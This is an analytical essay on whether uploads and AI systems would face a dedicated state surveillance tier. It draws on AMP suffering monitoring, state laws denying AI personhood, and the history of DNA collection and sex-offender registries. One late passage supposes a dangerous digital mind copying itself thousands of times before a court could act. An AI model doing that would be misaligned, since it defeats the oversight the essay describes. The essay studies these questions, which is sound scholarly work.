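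Silicon is an easily observed proxy for the facts that matter, such as how many copies of a mind exist, how fast it runs and how much spare computing power it controls. A minimum driving age is a sensible proxy even though it excludes some careful teenagers, because testing every child's judgement would be difficult and children soon grow old enough to drive. An upload, however, will not grow out of silicon, and her host can measure her computing use more easily than an inspector can interpret her thoughts. Metering computing would also cover biological people who control large numbers of servers.

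Bostrom and Shulman's proposed inspector, which would forget what it had seen, does not solve the problem, because forgetting would not undo a violation of privacy. They themselves suggest that an AI able to build a detailed model of someone's inner thoughts might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking.

### Monitoring to prevent suffering

A state might instead want to monitor digital minds for their own benefit. Philosophers have proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP) to keep digital minds from suffering. They fear that digital minds might be so numerous or think so fast that their suffering could one day exceed that of all biological creatures, without anyone knowing.

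AMP would let people create an advanced digital system only if they could tell roughly what its experiences were like. A system passes AMP's test only if a series of small changes could turn it into a normally functioning human. The changes must be physically possible, though nobody has to carry them out. Each one can replace no more than a tenth of the system and must preserve the way the whole system functions.

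The reasoning relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose somebody replaces a person's neurons with chips that do the same job, and at the end she sees green where she used to see red. If the whole brain is replaced in ten steps, at least one step must change the colour noticeably. An engineer could switch that part of her brain back and forth between neurons and chips, and the colour she sees would change each time. But because the chips function exactly as the neurons did, she would keep reporting that nothing had changed. AMP's proponents think a rational person could not be so badly mistaken about her own experience. They conclude that the original brain and its digital replacement would have similar experiences, if the replacement is conscious at all.

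Once a system passed the test, people would monitor its functional states and prevent any that accompany suffering in humans. They could, for example, shield it from distressing stimuli or change how it processes them.

The proponents acknowledge several limits. The test would favour uploads and exclude most systems built by machine learning, because their internal organisation differs too much from a human brain's. Researchers would need a theoretical way to verify that a system passes, since building the intermediate systems would create minds not yet approved under AMP. The proponents also say that anyone using AMP should first consider other moral requirements, such as respect for autonomy. They recognise that changing a mind's attitudes so that its pain no longer counts as suffering could amount to brainwashing.

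The uploaded citizen would be easier to monitor than a less human system, but she could also tell people when she was suffering. Officials do not stop biological adults from grieving or from exhausting themselves in a marathon. She might reasonably accept a monitor that alerted a doctor of her choice and refuse one that reported to the police. AMP better supports monitoring an AI system that cannot ask for help, or whose developer has trained it to deny that it suffers. Even then, the need to prevent suffering would not justify using the same readings to search for crimes.

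### Who could sue

Equal protection applies only to a "person", so the uploaded citizen would first have to convince a court that she is one. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine American state legislatures have introduced or passed measures denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House passed one such bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* records no action on it after 21 April.

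Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws that explicitly exclude AI from legal personhood. North Dakota's legislature removed such a prohibition from its 2023 bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*), though the state is often listed with the other three.

The legislators had concerns other than uploads. Liebman reports that Idaho's sponsor warned about legal rights for farm animals and about a planned robot brothel in Texas, while Utah's objected to cases involving a river and an elephant. Tennessee's sponsors worried about chatbots on ballots and robots as company executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). A court might therefore hesitate to apply these laws to a former biological citizen, but their wording could still be used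 against her.

Under Idaho's 2022 law, AI and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", but the law does not define AI. A digital copy of a woman's mind could argue that she is not artificial intelligence, and that she is asking the state to keep recognising her personhood, not to grant it. Utah's 2024 law would defeat the second argument, because it prevents courts and other government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI or inanimate objects.

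The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but it uses that definition only in a clause excluding from legal personhood any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not human. Taxonomic domains classify living organisms, so the clause may not apply to an upload. Utah would more likely argue that the upload is an AI, which the chapter does not define, or that she is just the server she runs on.

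Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, is the most likely to cover her. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the word "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine". A state lawyer could easily describe an upload as a software program. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, an amendment removed a definition limiting "natural person" to living members of *Homo sapiens*, so she might still rely on Tennessee laws that protect natural persons. The state could reply that a natural person must first be a person.

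Denying a digital mind legal personhood could also weaken the case for policing it. Utah's definition of legal personhood covers obligations as well as rights, and if a digital mind had no legal obligations, it would be hard to explain how it could commit a crime. But if the mind were legally an object, the state might not need a separate surveillance category for it, because police could ask the company that owned the server for permission to inspect the server.

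Supporters of these laws reasonably worry that companies will blame their software for harm it causes. Legislatures could prevent that by making companies liable, without denying personhood to every future system. The Regulatory Review reports that none of the measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its bill expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or required them to review it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed substantially.

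The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case that May on justiciability grounds, meaning the court could not properly decide the dispute. The Regulatory Review still described the challenge as pending in June 2026.

State definitions do not control who counts as a person under the federal Constitution. Federal law lets citizens and other persons sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights, so the uploaded citizen could argue in federal court that she is still the same citizen. If the judge accepted that, Tennessee's definition could not remove her federal rights. An AI system would have a harder case. Liebman writes that no court or jurisdiction has recognised one as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia's apparent grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia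 in 2017, which was probably a publicity stunt.

A hosting company could sue even if neither of them could, because companies are legal persons and Idaho's law expressly protects their status. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that made them show their guest registers to police on demand. The Supreme Court ruled for the owners because they couldn't get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. A hosting company might win similar protection for its machines, but it would be defending its own rights. If it agreed to the inspections, there might be nobody to challenge them for the mind on its server.

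## How surveillance of a class grows, how it is cut back, and what that predicts

If nobody could challenge a surveillance tier for digital minds in court, officials and legislators would decide how far it reached. The tiers for humans give some idea of what they might do. An American DNA database that began with people convicted of violent crimes now includes millions of immigration detainees, and sex offender registration has grown similarly. Governments have cut some tiers back, though often only partly.

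### DNA: from violent offenders to immigration detainees

In the 1980s, American states began taking DNA from people convicted of sexual and other violent crimes, as Hanson (2022) explains in *The Use of DNA by the Criminal Justice System*. A laboratory turns each sample into a profile, which the police compare with traces from crime scenes. Congress authorised a national database in 1994, and the FBI launched it in 1998 with nine states taking part.

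In 2000 Congress let federal agencies collect DNA from people convicted of certain offences. It added terrorism and all violent crimes in 2001, and every felony in 2004. In 2005 it added anyone under federal arrest, along with foreigners in federal detention who were not permanent residents. The Department of Justice's *DNA-Sample Collection and Biological Evidence Preservation in the Federal Jurisdiction* (2008) lists these steps. States also passed laws to collect DNA on arrest. Louisiana's was the first, in 1997, and 31 states had them by June 2012, according to the National Institute of Justice's *DNA Sample Collection from Arrestees* (2012).

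The U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. King* (2013) concerned one of these laws. Police arrested Alonzo King in April 2009 for threatening a group with a shotgun, and staff at the booking centre swabbed his cheek for DNA. Nearly four months later, his profile matched DNA from an unsolved 2003 rape. He received a life sentence for the rape.

The Court voted five to four to uphold the swab as a routine booking procedure, like fingerprinting. Justice Kennedy reasoned that the police need to know whom they are holding, including what else that person may have done, and that a swab is quick and painless. He relied on King's arrest being for a serious offence and supported by probable cause. He also noted that Maryland law allowed the state to take DNA only from people charged with violent crimes or burglary, barred it from testing a sample until the person's first court hearing on the charge, and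 required it to destroy the sample if the case did not end in a conviction.

Justice Scalia argued in dissent that Maryland's real purpose was to solve crimes, which had never justified a search without suspicion. The facts support him, since the police already knew King's name, address and date of birth, and the database compared his profile with traces left by unknown offenders. Scalia also pointed out that Maryland could have taken King's DNA after convicting him over the shotgun incident. The ruling therefore mattered only for people who were not later convicted of the crime they were arrested for. He predicted that the limit to serious offences would not last, because DNA identifies a traffic offender just as well.

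The largest expansion of DNA collection since then has covered immigration detainees, many of whom had not been accused of a crime. Congress had authorised this in 2005, so *King* did not cause it. The 2008 rules let DHS exempt detainees when collecting their DNA was not feasible, and for a decade it exempted most of them. The Department of Justice ended the exemption in 2020, arguing in *DNA-Sample Collection From Immigration Detainees* that collection had become cheaper and easier, and that the government interests recognised in *King* applied equally to these detainees.

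This argument has some merit. Crossing the border illegally is a crime, so prosecutors could have charged many of the detainees, and pursuing someone is much harder after he has been removed from the country. The Department cited a man believed to have murdered at least seven people between 1997 and 1999. Officers had caught him and returned him to Mexico eight times in about 17 months, and a DNA match might have stopped him.

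But the Department applied the reasoning in *King* without the limits that had made the search of King easier to defend. Detainees can have their DNA taken without being under arrest for a serious crime, or for any crime. By the end of 2020, DHS was also taking DNA from asylum seekers who had come to legal ports of entry, according to *DNA Collection in Immigration Custody and the Threat of Genetic Surveillance*.

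The national DNA database held 23,212 profiles of detainees in August 2016 and 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to figures that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law has updated since publishing *Raiding the Genome* (2024). The government added nearly a million of them in the last year of that period. The FBI keeps detainees' profiles in an index labelled "Offender", where their share has risen from about 0.2 percent before the 2020 change to more than 17 percent.

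Officials said in 2020 that DNA data from immigration detainees would not and could not be used for surveillance, according to NPR's *Trump Administration Poised to Start Collecting DNA From Immigration Detainees* (2020). But in March 2025, an ICE lawyer wrote that the "primary purpose" of the power to collect DNA was to build a national database for solving crimes, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. The same article reports that border officers sent the FBI the DNA profiles of 492 children under 14 between January 2025 and January 2026.

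The programme has reached citizens too. The Georgetown centre counted more than 2,000 DNA samples that border officers took from U.S. citizens between 2020 and 2024. In *Raiding the (U.S. Citizen) Genome* (2025), it reports that some of these citizens had not been arrested, charged or convicted.

The growth may still have prevented some crime, though the favourable evidence from Denmark covers only men who had been charged.

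### Federal registration law from 1994 to 2006

The 1994 act that authorised the DNA database also contained the first federal law on sex offender registration, named after Jacob Wetterling, a boy abducted in Minnesota. States that did not register people convicted of sexual violence or certain crimes against children would lose part of a federal grant. Most registrants had to keep their details up to date for ten years. States could tell the public about registrants but did not have to.

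Congress passed two more laws in 1996. Megan's Law required states to release information needed to protect the public. The Pam Lychner Act created a national database at the FBI and required lifetime registration for people with repeat or aggravated offences.

The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 replaced these rules with three levels, based on the offence, that require people to register for 15 years, 25 years or life. Those at the top level must report in person four times a year. The act also covered some offenders as young as 14, and made failure to register a federal crime with a sentence of up to ten years. In 2007 the Attorney General applied the act to people convicted before it passed.

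In little more than a decade, the federal standard went from a ten-year register that states could keep private to a public one on which many people stay for life. Prescott and Rockoff's research supports the original police register better than the later decision to make it public. Each law is named after a victim, which makes it hard to vote against, while people who had to register needlessly are mostly unknown to the public. But years after the 2006 act, most states had not met all its requirements, and many accepted a smaller grant instead.

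### What drives the growth

Once data is stored, people tend to find new uses for it. Most American jurisdictions keep the original DNA sample after a laboratory has made the profile, partly so that they can test it again as technology improves. In 2017 the FBI expanded the profile from 13 places on the genome to 20. Kennedy wrote in *King* that testing samples for a predisposition to disease would raise new privacy concerns, and the samples needed for such tests are already in storage.

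Profiles also tend to stay in the database. In most states, a person whose case collapses has to ask for his profile to be removed, and very few do. Hanson cites a sample of four such states where officials had removed less than 1 percent of the profiles eligible for removal.

When surveillance becomes easier, limits that had only a practical basis disappear. DHS exempted detainees from DNA collection because swabbing them was difficult, and did not say that they had a right to refuse. When the Department of Justice proposed ending the exemption, it pointed to the high-volume processing system the FBI had built since 2005. Practical limits still restrict collection a little. In fiscal year 2022, border officers took DNA from about 634,000 of the nearly 1.7 million people they encountered. Some of the others were exempt, but officers had also run short of kits.

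Satellite tracking spread even faster. Florida became the first state to track broad classes of sex offenders in 2005, and by 2012 another 41 states and the District of Columbia had followed. *Satellite-Based Monitoring in North Carolina and Beyond After State v. Grady* (Everett and Gerding, 2022) attributes the spread to GPS technology, a push to reduce prison numbers, and fear of sex offenders.

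Contractors can also gain from closer surveillance. GEO Group, for example, earns more when ICE replaces phone check-ins with ankle monitors. There is less evidence that contractors drove the growth of the DNA database, which the FBI runs itself. But public agencies have budgets to defend too, and the FBI asked for 45 more positions and $23.4 million for its DNA work in its 2027 budget request.

Finally, many of the people under surveillance cannot vote. Foreigners cannot vote in federal elections, and many states bar parolees from voting. The Department of Justice received more than 41,000 comments on its 2020 DNA rule, most of them apparently prompted by an ACLU petition, and did not change the rule. But being able to vote may not be enough. San Diego County inspected welfare applicants' homes for 24 years, and the applicants who were citizens could vote throughout that time.

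### What the retreats had in common

| Measure | What ended or narrowed it | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego's home visits | County supervisors, after corrected figures showed that the visits cost more than they saved | The federal ruling that allowed them |
| Florida's drug tests | A court that asked for evidence of an unusual drug problem | Room for tests that a particular programme needs |
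| The Dutch SyRI system | A court that could not check how it chose people | The state's power to combine records under a clearer law |
| Special registration after 2001 | Officials, who had newer systems | Those systems, and a wider registration drive in 2025 |
| Michigan's registry | A court that treated the added burdens as punishment | Most of the reporting duties |
| North Carolina's satellite tracking | A court that asked for evidence and individual review | Lifetime tracking for some offenders, now after a hearing |
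| Canada's automatic registration | A court that objected to registering people who posed no increased risk | Automatic registration for some serious and repeat offenders |
| Britain's lifetime registration | A court that required a review | Lifetime registration, with a review after 15 years |

Courts were involved in most of these cutbacks, but officials ended San Diego's visits and special registration after courts had upheld both. Neither of the officials' reasons would protect digital minds if inspection were cheap and produced information that was unavailable any other way.

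Demanding evidence helped in Florida and North Carolina, where the state had little to show. Individual review was more durable than time limits on surveillance. North Carolina's legislature removed its ten-year cap in less than two years but kept the hearings. In all four cases involving offenders, the legislature kept or restored much of the system after losing in court. That may be reasonable when the new version fixes the fault the judges found, as Britain's review did.

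A change of judges can undo a cutback in surveillance. North Carolina's supreme court ruled for Torrey Grady in 2019 but for the state in Donald Hilton's case in 2021, after elections had changed its majority. Everett and Gerding, who represented Grady, see no legal or factual reason for the different outcomes. The new majority said that offenders like Hilton are more dangerous, but that does not explain why it also considered the ankle monitor less of a burden, since the monitor burdens every wearer equally.

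### Six predictions for a silicon tier

These predictions assume that a legislature has created a surveillance tier for digital minds and that the law recognises some of those minds as persons.

Governments will rely on consent in hosting contracts. A legislature could require every company that runs minds to include inspection in its terms of service, much as California put searches in Samson's parole form. Everett and Gerding describe *Belleau v. Wall* (2016), in which a federal appeals court upheld lifetime satellite tracking in Wisconsin. Judge Posner suggested that if the tracking had been unconstitutional, the state could probably have made it a condition of supervised release. *Lebron* is the best counterexample, because the Eleventh Circuit did not accept a signed consent form as justification for Florida's drug tests. The prediction would be wrong if a law allowed minds to refuse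 inspection and still find a host.

Legislatures will describe the tier as safety regulation. Alaska called its registry civil regulation, which helped the state apply it to people who had offended before the law existed. The same label would help a legislature include minds that were already running. Describing the search as identification had a similar advantage in *King*. Courts do not always accept such labels. Michigan's highest court rejected the civil label in 2025, and in *Park v. State* (2019), Georgia's highest court struck down lifetime tracking, mainly because its purpose was not separate from ordinary law enforcement. The prediction would be wrong if a legislature treated mind-reading as a criminal search from the start and required a warrant.

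Officials will find new uses for the data they collect. British officials could use location records from migrants' GPS tags to test claims about family life, and ICE obtained addresses that people had given to the tax agency. A copy of a mind's internal states would be more like a stored DNA sample than a DNA profile, because a better tool could later extract information the first inspector had not looked for. Legislatures can limit such reuse. Maryland bans searches of its DNA database for an offender's relatives, and unauthorised testing can bring up to five years in prison. It would count strongly against the prediction if independent audits found, over, say, ten years, no use of the readings beyond their original purpose.

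Supporters of the tier will cite its own records as a reason to extend it. As Murphy (2013) recounts, Maryland's lawyer opened her argument in *King* by reporting that the state's arrestee samples had produced 225 matches, 75 prosecutions and 42 convictions. Scalia replied that unreasonable searches would produce more convictions too, so the figures proved "absolutely nothing". That is a little too strong, since the figures did show that the searches caught offenders. But they could not show whether arrestees were more likely than other people to have committed unsolved crimes, and detection bias would create the same problem with digital minds. San Diego is the counterexample, because its corrected figures counted against its programme. To disprove the prediction, a government would have to publish a fair comparison of uploads and humans and change the tier to match.

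Permanent surveillance without individual review is the part of the tier most likely to lose in court, and when it does, the legislature will add hearings and keep the rest. The rulings in Grady's case, Canada's *Ndhlovu* and Britain's *F and Thompson* support the first prediction, and what legislatures did afterwards supports the second. Two American cases are evidence against the first. Connecticut avoided hearings on dangerousness by basing registration on conviction alone, and Posner upheld lifetime tracking of a 73-year-old man who was no longer under supervision. But both measures applied to people with convictions, and the uploaded citizen has none. These predictions would be wrong if the highest courts of several countries upheld lifelong monitoring of uploads without review, or if legislatures let the tier lapse after losing in court.

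Inspections that begin before an AI system is legally recognised as a person will continue afterwards. If a legislature recognised the system as a person, the developer would keep its existing access until somebody decided to end it. The uploaded citizen would face the same problem if hardware inspections began before she uploaded. According to Everett and Gerding, after Grady won, some people in his category were not promptly freed from their monitors, and one trial judge wrongly refused to order a removal. Naturalisation is a good counterexample because it ends ICE's monitoring. The prediction would be wrong if a personhood statute ended existing access or required a warrant to continue it.

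### How far to trust the predictions

These predictions rest on about a dozen programmes, mostly American, and most are well documented because somebody sued. A tier that stayed small, or that officials quietly abandoned, would rarely have led to a court judgment. The cases therefore probably exaggerate how much tiers grow and how often courts intervene. The predictions also came from these cases, so the cases cannot independently test them.

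The predictions about new uses and inertia deserve the most confidence because they depend mainly on how offices work, and keeping a record usually takes less effort than deleting it. The predictions about consent and the civil label are weaker because they depend more on American law. European courts, for example, have reviewed registration even after accepting that it was not punishment. The prediction about losing in court is the weakest, because courts in Georgia and in the federal circuit that includes Wisconsin reached opposite results on similar tracking.

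Surveillance of digital minds could also grow faster than surveillance of any human class. Monitoring them would require no swabs or ankle straps, so the shortages that slowed DNA collection might never arise. A dangerous mind could also copy itself thousands of times before a court held a hearing, which would give the government a much better reason to act quickly than it has with parolees or immigrants.

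Direct access to thought might instead reduce surveillance. Governments defend rules for a whole class partly by saying that nobody can tell which members are dangerous. If inspectors could tell by reading a mind, they could clear most minds and leave them alone. But they would have to intrude on each mind once to learn that the intrusion was unnecessary, and because minds change, officials could argue for looking again.

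Political power is the hardest thing to predict. The uploaded citizen would keep her vote if the law accepted her as the same person, and digital minds could become numerous enough to vote to abolish the tier. But Shulman and Bostrom suggested strict limits on the votes of copies, which could leave digital minds with as little influence over the tier as immigrants have over ICE. Even without votes, digital minds might have influence through companies that depended on their work. But biological voters could foresee losing their majority, and that fear might lead them to support the tier while they still had one.
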